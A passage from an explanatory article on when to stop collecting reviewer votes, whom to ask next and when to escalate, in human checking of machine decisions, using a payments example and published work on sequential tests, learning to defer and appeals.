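A lead of two is easily confused with two matching answers. Rapidata's *Early Stopping*, the documentation for a commercial labelling service, describes "quorum stopping", which stops collecting answers once a fixed number of people give the same one. With a quorum of two, a two-to-one vote settles the case. This is the majority rule that skips the third review when the first two agree, and it costs 3,486. A rule that requires a lead of two would instead ask a fourth reviewer after a two-to-one vote, where the evidence is weakest.

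Asking reviewers one at a time can be slow, but the controller always needs at least two answers, so it can ask for the first two together. If those answers disagree, it needs at least two more and can ask for both together again.

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently.

### Wald's test

Some organisations would rather set limits on their error rates than put a price on each mistake. The statistician Abraham Wald published a stopping rule for this in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The controller starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each answer, which in the example is 8 for a flag and 2/9 for an approval. It stops when the ratio reaches one of two boundaries:

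block when the ratio is at least (1 − β) ÷ α

let through when the ratio is at most β ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the share of right decisions the organisation is willing to block, and β is the share of wrong decisions it is willing to let through. If the upper boundary is A, any series of answers that ends in a block is at least A times as likely for a wrong payment as for a right one. So a controller that blocks a share 1 − β of the wrong payments can block at most a share (1 − β) ÷ A of the right ones. Setting this limit equal to α gives the formula for A.

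Suppose the company is willing to block 2 percent of correct payments and let through 5 percent of incorrect ones. The upper boundary is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5, and the lower is 0.05 ÷ 0.98 = 0.051. Two flags give a ratio of 64, so the controller blocks the payment. Two approvals give 0.049, so the controller lets it through. One of each gives 1.8, which is between the boundaries, so the controller asks for another review. A payment with one flag needs four approvals to get through, because three bring the ratio down only to 0.088.

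With these boundaries, the controller blocks 1.2 percent of right payments and lets through 4.4 percent of wrong ones, using 2.7 reviews per payment. Both error rates are below the limits because each answer changes the ratio by a large step, so the ratio usually overshoots the boundary. The total cost is about 3,258, a little more than the best rule's 3,176.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer answers on average, whether the decision is right or wrong. But the test doesn't use the base error rate. If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, two flags would still reach the upper boundary, even though the error probability would be only 6 percent. Given the costs in the example, the controller would then be blocking payments that should go through. A company that knows its base error rate and its costs should set boundaries on the error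 probability instead.

### How much flexible stopping saves

When the number of reviews is fixed, an obvious case gets as many as a doubtful one. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, calculate how much a more flexible rule can reduce errors. In their example, each question has two equally likely answers, and each label is right 75 percent of the time. With twenty labels for every question, the majority is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. If labelling instead stops once one answer leads by about ten labels, the average is still twenty labels per question, but the error rate falls to 0.0017 percent.

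The buyer gets fewer labels for questions where the evidence quickly becomes strong and more for those where it stays weak. Flexible stopping can also change which source of labels is better. Li and Liu compare these labels with a pool in which nine labels out of ten are blank and the tenth comes from an expert who is right 99.9 percent of the time. With twenty labels fixed in advance, the expert pool has the higher error, 6.1 percent, because sometimes no expert answers. With flexible stopping, its error is 0.0005 percent, lower than the other pool's.

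These tiny error rates depend on independent labels whose accuracy is the same for every question. They show the mathematical advantage of flexible stopping but don't indicate what a team of human reviewers could achieve.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, study the rule of stopping at a fixed lead. They show that it is the same as Wald's test when reviewers are equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions. If φ is the odds that a reviewer answers correctly and d is the required lead, then:

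chance that the verdict is correct = φᵈ ÷ (1 + φᵈ)

average number of answers = d × (φ + 1) ÷ (φ − 1) × (φᵈ − 1) ÷ (φᵈ + 1)

For reviewers who are right 75 percent of the time, φ is 3. A lead of two makes the verdict 90 percent accurate and takes 3.2 answers on average. A lead of four makes it 98.8 percent accurate and takes 7.8. Increasing the lead by one multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by three but adds only about two answers.

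Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis apply these formulas to data from a financial institution, where software flags transactions that may be money laundering and investigators decide which alerts to escalate. Junior investigators were right about 74.7 percent of the alerts on average, and senior ones about 84.0 percent. To reach 98 percent accuracy, the juniors would need a lead of four, which would take 7.89 answers on average, and the seniors would need a lead of three, which would take 4.35. Although a senior's answer costs 50 percent more, the senior team would be 17 percent cheaper per alert.

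This calculation applies one average accuracy to every alert, which could make it too optimistic. In another of Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's datasets, 39 people each identified the birds in 108 photographs. They were right 63.6 percent of the time on average, so the formula gives 90 percent accuracy for a lead of four. When Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated the vote using the answers people actually gave for each photograph, the accuracy was 75.5 percent. For roughly a third of the photographs, most people gave the wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong verdict more likely for those.

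Flexible stopping still saved some answers in the bird test. Stopping once one answer led by two votes was as accurate as a majority of five, at 70.8 percent, and used 3.41 answers per photograph instead of 3.86. The saving was small partly because the majority vote also stopped early, as soon as the remaining votes could not change the result.

### A cap on the number of reviews

The rules so far have no upper limit on reviews, and a contested case could go on for a long time. Most organisations have a limited number of reviewers, or a deadline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, extend Wald's test to include a cap. Their method, Ada-SPRT, also chooses which person to ask next. It looks for the rule with the lowest risk, which they define as the expected cost of errors plus the expected cost of labels. In the terms of the payments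 example:

risk = share of right payments × chance of blocking one × 10 + share of wrong payments × chance of letting one through × 100 + average number of reviews × 1

For the three-reviewer majority vote that skips unnecessary third reviews, this is 0.9 × 0.028 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.104 × 100 + 2.19, or 3.49 per payment. The main version of Ada-SPRT gives both kinds of error equal weight, but Li and colleagues show that the method also works with unequal weights.

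Li and colleagues prove that under a cap, the best rule's boundaries never move apart as the controller uses up its reviews, and that they meet at the cap. The table gives the boundaries for the payments example and the lowest possible total cost of 1,000 payments for each number of reviews per payment that the company could start with.

| Reviews still allowed | Ask again if the error probability is between | Total cost with this cap |
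|---|---|---|
| None | (block above 9.1%) | 9,000 |
| 1 | 2.5% and 28% | 3,900 |
| 2 | 1.9% and 54% | 3,900 |
| 3 | 1.8% and 69% | 3,486 |
| No limit | 1.7% and 73% | 3,176 |

The boundaries narrow because a review is worth less when fewer can follow it. A payment with an error probability of 47 percent is worth reviewing again if two reviews are left, but not if only one is left. Raising the cap from one review to two saves nothing in this example, because the second review is useful only if a third can settle a disagreement. With a cap of six, the cost is 3,186, almost as low as with no limit.

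A low cap on labels reduces accuracy more when individual reviewers are unreliable. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 50 workers of mixed quality, accuracy was 92.6 percent with a cap of ten labels and 97.7 percent with a cap of twenty. The average number of labels rose only from 9.3 to 14.5, because many cases finished before reaching the cap.

Li and colleagues also tested Ada-SPRT on 800 pairs of sentences. For each pair, ten people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. A model that estimated each worker's reliability was 92.9 percent accurate using all 8,000 labels. Ada-SPRT reached 92.1 percent with 3,438 labels, or 43 percent of the total.

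More than half of those labels were for the first 200 pairs, for which the program used all ten labels to estimate the base rate and each worker's reliability. The other 600 pairs needed only 2.4 labels each. A company with many thousands of cases could therefore save a larger share of its labels if its reviewers' reliability stayed the same. The saving came partly from asking better workers and partly from stopping early. On the bird photographs, the method used 30 percent of the labels, but accuracy fell from 89.1 to 85.7 percent.

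### When the difficulty of a case is unknown

Wald's test and Ada-SPRT assume that each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates are the same for every case. If cases differ in difficulty, a long run of split answers suggests that the case is hard and the answers are less reliable. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis report that Mechanical Turk once offered the fixed-lead rule as a standard option. Users complained that a vote of seven to two was less convincing than six to one, although the lead is five in both, and the option eventually disappeared.

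The results from the bird photographs support this complaint. With a required lead of two votes, the verdict was right 84.3 percent of the time after a 2–0 vote, 82.9 percent after 3–1, and 79.6 percent after 4–2. If every photograph had been equally hard, the three figures would have been the same.

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, propose a rule that does not require the difficulty in advance. After t answers, the controller stops and accepts the leading answer if:

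lead ≥ C × √t − ε × t

The lead is the difference in votes between the two answers. The square root is used because, if reviewers were only guessing, the lead would grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers. It would typically be about 3 after ten answers and about 10 after a hundred. The constant C determines how far the lead must exceed what guessing would produce. A larger C means fewer errors but more reviews.

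The last term, with ε (epsilon), keeps the controller from asking too many reviewers about cases that may never be clear. Abraham and colleagues measure difficulty by the gap between the shares of reviewers who would give each answer. With ε = 0.2, the rule accepts more errors on cases where the gap is below 0.2, meaning opinion is split more evenly than 60 to 40.

With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, the required lead is 2.9 after three answers, 3.7 after six and 5 after 25. A vote of three to nothing or five to one is enough to stop, but four to two is not. The required lead falls after 25 answers and reaches zero at 100, so every case ends by then. A company with few reviewers would need a much larger ε or a separate cap on the number of answers.

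Without ε, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ gap². A case that splits reviewers 55 to 45 takes about 25 times as many answers as one that splits them 75 to 25. With ε, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (gap + ε)², and for ε = 0.2 the 55-to-45 case takes only about five times as many. In simulations with 100,000 cases, values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best trade-off between errors and cost.

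The rule came from data on Microsoft's internal labelling platform, which the company used for tasks such as evaluating its search engine. Abraham and colleagues analysed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 questions, each with at least 50 answers. The questions varied widely in difficulty and no level was much more common than the others, so a rule tuned for one level would have suited few of them.

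Worker skill also mattered far more on hard questions than on easy ones. On the easiest ninth of questions, the worst ninth of workers had an error rate only 4 percentage points higher than the best ninth. On the hardest ninth, the difference was 50 points. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's.

This finding led to a version of the rule in which every worker starts with a weight of 1. Each further answer raises the weight of good workers by, say, 5 percent and lowers the weight of poor ones by 5 percent. An easy case ends before the weights have changed much, whereas a contested one increasingly depends on the better workers. In simulations that used the error rates from the Microsoft data, this version beat both equal and fixed weights, and the exact percentage made little difference.

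Abraham and colleagues tested the square-root rule, with equal weights, on the same 800 sentence pairs as Ada-SPRT. Taking the majority of all ten answers gave the wrong result about 11 percent of the time. The square-root rule had about the same error rate with about six answers on average. Ada-SPRT was more accurate and used fewer answers, but it had to estimate every worker's reliability first. The square-root rule doesn't need those estimates, so it is better suited to a company with little data on its reviewers. It does need values for C and ε, which the company can fit to audited cases.

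### Stopping at the first apparent consensus

A controller could instead use an ordinary significance test, which calculates how likely the observed vote would be if reviewers were evenly split. The test's stated error rate applies when the number of answers is fixed in advance. Running the test after every answer and stopping at the first positive result produces more false positives than that rate.

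Suppose reviewers are equally likely to flag or approve a case, so there is no real consensus to find. If the controller collects 20 answers and tests them once at the 5 percent level, it needs a vote of at least 15 to 5 to report a consensus. This happens by chance 4.1 percent of the time. If it applies the same test after every answer, it can also stop and report a consensus at 6 to 0, 8 to 1, 10 to 2 and so on. The chance of reporting a false consensus within 20 answers then rises to 10.7 percent, because each check is another opportunity for error. With no limit on the number of answers, a false consensus would eventually appear in every such case.

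Cruder stopping rules do worse. *BARS* (2026), a paper on majority votes among repeated answers from AI models, describes a rule that stops once a set number of consecutive answers agree. If that number is three, the rule has an 83 percent chance of stopping within ten answers even when opinion is evenly split.

The error probability from Bayes' rule does not have this problem if the base error rate and the reviewers' rates are correct. Of all payments that reach an error probability of 0.55 percent, 0.55 percent are wrong, no matter how often the controller checked. The problem can arise when the controller doesn't know these rates, or judges the difficulty of a case from the same votes that it uses to decide when to stop.

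The square-root rule with a fixed C and no ε will also eventually stop on an evenly split case, because chance will produce a large enough lead. To prove the rule reliable, Abraham and colleagues therefore let C rise slowly with the number of answers. Their experiments used a constant C, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the version they tested.

Several papers from 2026 use a newer kind of test that stays valid however often one checks it. The test keeps a running score, called an e-process, which starts at 1 and on average does not grow if the hypothesis under test is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches a level L is then at most 1 ÷ L. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses such scores to decide when an AI model should stop reasoning.

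In Wald's test, for example, the next answer for a right payment is either a flag, with probability 0.1, which multiplies the ratio by 8, or an approval, with probability 0.9, which multiplies it by 2/9. The average multiplier is (0.1 × 8) + (0.9 × 2/9) = 1. The chance that a right payment ever reaches a ratio of 64 is therefore at most 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, even if the controller never stops asking.

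When nobody knows how likely reviewers are to flag a case, a controller can test for an even split with a score that averages over all possible shares of flags:

score = 2ᵗ ÷ ((t + 1) × number of ways to choose which of the t reviewers flagged)

Stopping when this score reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false consensus below 5 percent, however many answers the controller collects. This rule requires stronger evidence, so a unanimous vote needs eight answers instead of six, and a vote of 20 answers must be at least 17 to 3 instead of 15 to 5. *Best-of-∞* (2025), which studies votes among AI answers, notes that stopping rules with such guarantees tend to be conservative and can collect more answers than necessary.

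With more than two possible answers, the leading one can change during the vote. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) handles this by keeping a separate score for each answer, so a change of leader does not invalidate the evidence collected so far. The test establishes only which answer most voters would give. Treating that answer as correct also requires assuming that the majority is usually right, which the paper checks separately.

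If the company has fixed the size of the panel, it can save reviews without a statistical test. For example, it can skip the third review after two matching answers. *EMS* (2026) applies the same idea to larger votes among AI agents. With nine voters, the vote can end after five answers at the earliest.

A capped vote can also end without a convincing lead for either answer. Ada-SPRT must then choose the answer with the lower expected loss, while *BARS* allows the procedure to return no verdict. A company that allows this needs somewhere to send the unresolved cases.

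## Whom to ask next and when to escalate

When the answers so far leave a case between the two thresholds, the controller can ask another reviewer of the same kind, pass the case to an expert, or let the reviewers who disagree discuss it. Another vote is usually the cheapest option, but it resolves only some kinds of disagreement.

### Why reviewers disagree

When one reviewer flags a payment and another approves it, one may have misread a digit, or only one may know that the supplier recently changed banks. The company's rules may be unclear about whether a deposit needs an invoice, or the reviewers may differ on how much risk to take with a new supplier.

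| Cause | Another reviewer | An expert | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually settles it cheaply | Settles it at a higher price | Settles it if someone points out the slip |
| Missing knowledge | Helps only if the new reviewer has the knowledge | Usually settles it | Helps if someone in the group has the knowledge |
| An unclear rule | Adds one more reading of the rule | Helps if the expert may decide what the rule means | Can produce a clearer rule |
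| A difference of values | Adds one more opinion | Adds one more opinion, unless the expert has the authority to decide | Explains the difference but seldom removes it |

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested discussion with 316 crowd workers. Groups of two or three who disagreed about a text discussed it in a chat window. Some had to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, others whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Groups were less likely to agree if they blamed their disagreement on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were 88 percent lower if everyone in the group blamed personal taste than if nobody did. For a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence, they were 77 percent lower.

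Workers named these causes after the discussion, so those who had failed to agree may have been more likely to call the case subjective. Still, both the pattern and the workers' comments fit the table. Some workers in the second task said the written definition had settled the matter, while some in the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition.

To choose a remedy, the controller needs some sign of the cause. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate ambiguity, where each person is unsure, from disagreement, where people may each be sure but give different answers. They addressed ambiguity by adding context, and disagreement by having people discuss the case and write a guideline. They tested this on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Context reduced ambiguity by 21 and 26 percent among the most ambiguous tenth of cases, and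 the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 and 11 percent among the most disputed tenth.

Adding context to every case increased disagreement by 2 and 4 percent. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the cause reduced both problems among the most uncertain cases, but the reduction was not statistically significant across all cases. A controller that offers "sure" and "unsure" buttons can apply the same test. Two unsure answers suggest that the reviewers lack information. If one reviewer flags the case, another approves it and both are sure, that suggests the rule is unclear or their values differ. The controller can also ask reviewers to pick a reason from a short list, as Schaekermann and colleagues did.

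### What an expert is worth

Of 97 payments with one flag and one approval, 16 are wrong and 81 are right, an error probability of 16.5 percent. Suppose an expert is right 97 percent of the time about both kinds, and the controller follows the expert's answer. The cost per payment is:

expert's fee + 0.03 × (16 × 100 + 81 × 10) ÷ 97 = expert's fee + 0.75

An expert who charges 4 therefore costs 4.75 in total, less than the 5.13 for one more ordinary review. One who charges 6 costs 6.75. If the company's only alternative is a single ordinary review, it should pay an expert at most about 4.39.

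That comparison favours the expert because it leaves out another option, which is to keep asking ordinary reviewers until flags or approvals lead by two. The table compares these options at different stakes, with an ordinary review priced at 1.

| Cost of a wrong payment / a blocked right one | Block now | One more ordinary review | Ordinary reviews until a lead of two | Expert charging 4 | Expert charging 6 |
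|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 | 4.18 | 3.07 | 3.06 | 4.37 | 6.37 |
| 100 / 10 | 8.35 | 5.13 | 3.59 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| 200 / 20 | 16.70 | 9.27 | 4.67 | 5.49 | 7.49 |
| 1,000 / 100 | 83.51 | 42.34 | 13.24 | 11.45 | 13.45 |

Higher stakes make accuracy more important relative to the expert's fee. If there is time for only one more answer, the expert who charges 6 is too expensive at the original stakes but worth the fee when they double. With no limit on answers, ordinary reviewers are cheaper in the first three rows. In the last row the expert who charges 4 is cheaper, but only because the required lead of two is too low for such stakes. Requiring a lead of three would reduce the ordinary reviewers' cost to 6.57.

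So if reviewers err independently and there is plenty of time, an expert who charges four times as much is poor value. Experts are worth hiring mainly when deadlines are tight or cases are hard. Suppose reviewers disagree about payments that are hard to judge, and an ordinary reviewer is right on only 60 percent of them. Another approval would lower the error probability to 11.6 percent, still above the 9.1 percent at which blocking becomes cheaper. The controller would block the payment whatever the reviewer answered, so the review would be wasted. An expert who is still right 97 percent of the time would be worth up to 7.61, which is the 8.35 cost of blocking the payment minus the 0.75 cost of the expert's mistakes (calculated before rounding).

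A company should therefore measure the accuracy of both ordinary reviewers and experts on test items that reviewers have disagreed about in the past. Average accuracy over all cases can overstate how well ordinary reviewers do on the cases that reach this stage, and the same may be true of experts.

Discussion also takes time. If two reviewers each spend as long on it as on two reviews, it takes as much time as four reviews, and it must end in the right answer about 95 percent of the time to match one more ordinary review. But a discussion that produces a clearer rule can also prevent disagreements about later payments, which another vote cannot do.

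### Choosing the next reviewer

Even among ordinary reviewers, the best one to ask depends on the answers so far. Suppose the controller has time for one more answer and can ask either a strict or a lenient reviewer. The strict reviewer flags 95 percent of wrong payments but also 30 percent of right ones. The lenient reviewer flags 60 percent of wrong payments and 2 percent of right ones.

After one ordinary approval, the error probability is 2.4 percent and the controller would let the payment through. Only a flag could change that. A flag from the strict reviewer would raise the probability to 7.3 percent, which is not enough to block the payment, but a flag from the lenient reviewer would raise it to 43 percent, so the controller should ask the lenient reviewer. After one ordinary flag, the probability is 47 percent and only an approval could change the outcome. The strict reviewer's approval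 would lower it to 6 percent and the lenient reviewer's only to 27 percent, so the controller should ask the strict reviewer.

The best choice of reviewer can change when many reviews are left. The strict reviewer approves 70 percent of right payments, and each approval divides the odds of an error by 14, so a series of strict reviewers would clear a right payment faster than a series of lenient ones. Ada-SPRT, Li and colleagues' method for choosing reviewers and deciding when to stop with a limited number of reviews, therefore bases the choice on both the current odds and the number of reviews left. It works out the best reviewer for every combination of the two in advance, using the same backward calculation that gives the stopping thresholds.

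Li and colleagues compared Ada-SPRT with two simpler methods that look only one answer ahead. On the 800 sentence pairs, Ada-SPRT was right 92.1 percent of the time, and the others were right 86.9 and 82.5 percent of the time. On the bird photographs, Ada-SPRT reached 85.7 percent, while knowledge gradient, the better known of the two simpler methods, reached 74.6 percent. All the methods used the same number of labels for each case, so the difference probably comes mostly from their choice of whom to ask.

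A simpler rule is to ask the most reliable people first. Ertekin and colleagues do this in CrowdSense, their program that seeks another vote only if it could upset the result. CrowdSense rates each labeller by how often they have agreed with the weighted majority:

quality = (agreements + K) ÷ (votes + 2K)

The constant K keeps newcomers' ratings close to 50 percent. With K = 10, someone who has agreed once in one vote gets 52 percent, and someone who has agreed 99 times in 100 gets 91 percent. For each case, the program first asks the two labellers with the highest ratings and one at random, then goes down the list. It asks the next labeller if:

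(lead − quality of the next labeller) ÷ (votes so far + 1) < ε

The lead is the difference between the total ratings of the labellers who gave each answer. Suppose the first three labellers have ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the next has 0.75, and ε is 0.1. If the first three agree, the lead is 2.3 and the left side of the inequality is 0.39, which is above ε, so the program stops. If the third disagrees with the other two, the lead is 1.1 and the left side is 0.09, which is below ε, so the program asks the fourth.

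The random choice lets CrowdSense keep learning about people it would otherwise never ask. In a test on film ratings, starting with the three highest-rated labellers instead made it less accurate, and choosing everyone at random did much worse. On the same data, a majority of six random labellers out of 11 matched the full group's verdict for 84 percent of films, while the best single labeller matched it for 96 percent. CrowdSense beat both, according to Ertekin and colleagues.

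The researchers had added random errors to the answers of five of the 11 labellers, which made choosing well more valuable. In their other three datasets, most or all of the labellers were algorithms. CrowdSense is also designed to predict the majority's answer, not the correct one, so a company checking machine decisions should base its reviewers' ratings on test items instead.

### Routing cases with a trained program

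CrowdSense gives each person one rating for all cases, but an accountant may be best at invoices and a lawyer at contracts. In an approach called learning to defer, a program learns from past cases whether to give its own answer or pass the case on, and to whom. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states when asking pays:

expected loss without the expert − expected loss with the expert > expert's fee

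This is the calculation for the payments expert, except that the program estimates both losses from the details of each case.

Routing can help even when people have nearly the same average accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested it on images that people had labelled, treating three groups of labels as three experts. After the researchers added errors, the experts were right 44.5, 44.3 and 43.2 percent of the time. A trained program was more accurate than a rule that picked an expert at random whenever an image classifier was less than 50 percent confident. The experts it chose were also right substantially more often on the images it sent them.

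Learning which experts are good at which cases takes many answers, because the standard method asks every expert about every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) matched that method's accuracy with less than 40 percent of the queries. Experts can also be busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies programs that must account for queues and delayed feedback, and lists related methods that can choose several experts for one case.

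Passing a case from one judge to another can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a person and a machine each see one of two relevant facts. Either alone is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50 percent, but a program that combined the two facts could. For instance, if one person sees only the order and another sees only the invoice, neither can tell whether the amounts match. A controller that escalates a payment should therefore pass on the facts the first reviewers found and keep their answers in the calculation.

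Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use a program to choose whose answers to count. The program first makes a short list of possible labels, called a conformal prediction set. An image classifier gives each label a probability, and the program lists every label whose probability is above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using cases with known answers, so that the list would have included the right label in, say, 99.9 percent of them.

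Each expert gives a first answer. The program drops experts whose answer is not on the list and those whose record suggests they are more likely to be wrong than right. The remaining experts choose again from the list, and the program takes the majority answer. In simulations with five experts and ten possible labels, this method was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for a single expert, 96.3 percent for the classifier alone and 97.9 percent for the best earlier method in the comparison.

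The method saves no reviews because every expert has to answer first. The simulated experts made errors independently, but real experts who choose from the same machine-made list may share its mistakes. When the only possible answers are approve and flag, a list can barely narrow the choice.

### Testing reviewers on the task they will do

Reviewers who score equally well working alone can differ when they check someone else's answers, so a company that escalates to whoever scores best alone may choose the wrong reviewer. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), AI models answered multiple-choice exam questions alone, then reviewed answers that another model had drafted. Two of the models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each got 803 of 1,000 questions right alone. After reading the same drafts, Haiku-4-5 got 762 right and GPT-5.4-mini got 813.

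The number of right answers after a review is:

right answers in the draft + errors the reviewer repairs − right answers the reviewer spoils

| | Haiku-4-5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the draft | 786 | 786 |
| Errors repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Right answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Right answers after review | 762 | 813 |

The two models repaired almost the same share of the 214 errors, 46 and 43 percent. But Haiku-4-5 spoiled 15.5 percent of the right answers, leaving the answers worse overall than no review would have, while GPT-5.4-mini spoiled only 8.4 percent. Across drafts from four models, choosing a procedure by its results after review, with the option of keeping the draft, gave 2.9 percentage points more right answers on new questions than choosing the reviewer with the best solo score. In a second experiment, where a small model checked figures in numerical reports,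 choosing this way made no difference.

The formula also holds for people, and so does the reason for testing reviewers under working conditions, which is that answering a question is a different task from judging someone else's answer. If reviewers answer blind, solo accuracy is the right measure. If a senior reviewer sees the machine's answer or a colleague's, the company's test should show it too. The gap Bui and Mai found may not be the same size for people, because their study had no human participants and used questions chosen to produce disagreement. Nobody has shown that two equally accurate people can differ this much as reviewers, but some difference is plausible because wrong AI advice made people less accurate in Agudo and colleagues' experiments.

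Bui and Mai also show how to compare reviewers with fewer verified answers. If two reviewers give the same answer, the right answer can't change which one is ahead, so the company needs to check only the cases where they disagree. It can stop once the remaining cases can't change the result by more than it will accept. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this took 223 verified answers out of 700 on average.

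This method ranks reviewers but doesn't measure how accurate they are. Bui and Mai compared two ways of choosing the figure in 48 reports on electricity forecasts. The two differed on five reports and were both wrong on all five, so they were equally accurate. A check of all 48 then showed that each was right on only eight.

### Tiers in practice

Each escalation tier usually has fewer, more specialised people than the last. Gravity Spy, a project in which volunteers classify disturbances in gravitational-wave data, instead sends cases to different people from the start. According to *The future of hepatology*, software gives beginners the cases it is confident about and experienced volunteers the ambiguous ones. This also trains the beginners, who reached 95 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent in a control group. Because the software assigns cases by its own confidence, its confident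 mistakes go to the least experienced people.

Google DeepMind and its partners avoided that risk when they built *MultiVerse*, a set of test tasks for AI agents, by having two companies check every task (Yang, Gun et al., 2026). About 300 people at the first company wrote the tasks, which then went through three rounds of checks there. A team of about 60 at the second company checked every task again and sent defects back for correction. This team also saw several AI models' attempts at each task, which helped it tell a faulty task from a model's mistake. Checking everything takes more work than checking only disputed cases, but it can catch errors that all the first company's reviewers missed.

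An expert who takes over a case needs the evidence and the question in dispute, but not necessarily the earlier answers. Like the first reviewers, the expert can answer before seeing what others said and why. However, an expert who sees only disputed cases still knows that someone has flagged each one.

The number of rounds also needs a limit. Schaekermann and colleagues allowed two rounds of discussion, an hour apart, then asked each person privately for a final answer. In the payments example, one expert is enough for a payment with one flag and one approval. The expert's approval lowers the error probability to 0.6 percent, and a flag raises it to 86 percent. Both are outside the range where another ordinary review is worth its price.

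### Appeals

In an appeal, the person affected by a decision triggers the next review. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that people review some AI decisions only on appeal, because checking every decision loses much of the saving from automation. They model this on the US federal courts, where usually one judge hears a case, three hear the first appeal, and the nine Supreme Court justices mostly choose which further cases to take.

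Appeal courts review some questions afresh, but on others they change the first decision only if they find a clear error. Cohen and colleagues suggest the clear-error standard where the machine is probably more accurate, as in spotting marks on an X-ray, and a fresh review where fairness is in question. They also suggest sending similar appeals to one specialised team, which could notice patterns that can't be seen in a single case. For example, an algorithm that used past health costs to measure patients' needs gave Black patients fewer resources than equally ill white patients.

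Appeals reveal only mistakes that someone has a reason to report. A supplier whose payment is wrongly blocked will complain, but one who is overpaid may not. In the payments example, when reviewing stops at a lead of two, the company blocks 11 correct payments and lets 5.9 wrong ones through. Appeals are likely to correct only the wrongly blocked payments.

Appeals can fail even there if too many people make them. The same rule blocks 94 wrong payments. Suppose all 11 suppliers with right payments appeal, and so do half of those with wrong ones. An expert who is right 97 percent of the time would approve 10.7 right payments and 1.4 wrong ones. Because 12 percent of the approved payments would be wrong, the company should keep even these blocked. If a fee or penalty meant that only 5 percent of the suppliers with wrong payments appealed, that share would be 1.3 percent, and the appeals would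 save the company about 30 per 1,000 payments after paying the expert 4 per appeal.

Cohen and colleagues suggest fees and penalties for frivolous appeals, but they warn that sophisticated and well-resourced people may appeal more often than others with equally good cases. Free help with appeals could reduce that problem. They present their design as a proposal and note that little direct evidence compares it with other kinds of human review.

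The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months to appeal the removal of their content, and platforms may not decide these appeals by automated means alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to make a non-binding decision.

### While a case waits

A procedure needs a default action for the time between escalation and the answer. Suppose the payments expert charges 4 and takes three days, and each day's delay of a correct payment costs 1. Holding a payment that has a 16.5 percent chance of being wrong then adds 2.51 to the expected cost, for a total of 7.25. That is less than the 8.35 for blocking the payment outright, but more than the 5.13 for asking an ordinary reviewer who answers the same day.

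The company could instead release the payment at once and try to recover the money if the expert flags it. If it could recover 90 percent, the total would be 6.35, less than for holding the payment. Releasing is cheaper as long as the company can recover more than about 84 percent. For a decision that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, holding is usually the safer default. Courts can similarly suspend a judgment during an appeal by ordering a stay.

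The procedure should also state what happens when a deadline passes without an answer. If the controller releases payments automatically after three days, anyone who can flood the experts with disputed cases can get a forged invoice paid. If the controller blocks them instead, honest suppliers will be paid late when the experts are overloaded. A controller with too few experts can send them the cases where their answer would save the most money, which are often the largest payments rather than the most uncertain ones.

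### When there is no settled answer

Some cases stay unsettled no matter how many people review them. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues note that low agreement is typical even among experts in fields that rely partly on subjective criteria. Workers in the discussion experiment could therefore choose "irresolvable" as their final answer, which reduced the pressure to agree.

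Collecting more votes on disputed cases can be a waste. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* describes a program that learned from human labels to tell whether tweets were positive or negative. Collecting more labels for disputed tweets did not improve the program, but removing those tweets did. Removing disputed cases works for training data because not every tweet needs an answer, but a company still has to decide whether to pay a supplier.

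If a case reaches the limit on rounds and the reviewers still disagree about what the rule means or how much risk is acceptable, the controller can record the case as unsettled, still take the action with the lower expected loss, and send the question to whoever is responsible for the rule. Unsettled cases shouldn't become test items or count for or against any reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer who disagreed with the final action may not have made a mistake.

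## Counting the machine's answer as one of the votes

So far, only people's answers have counted as votes. But the machine decision under review also answers the same question, and it often comes from a system more accurate than the people checking it. A controller loses evidence if it ignores this answer, but it uses the same evidence twice if it counts the answer carelessly.

### Counting it once

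In the payments example, the starting odds of 1 to 9 already express how reliable the machine is. If the controller also counts the machine's proposal as an approval from a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, it divides the odds by 9 a second time. After one human approval, it then calculates an error probability of 0.27 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

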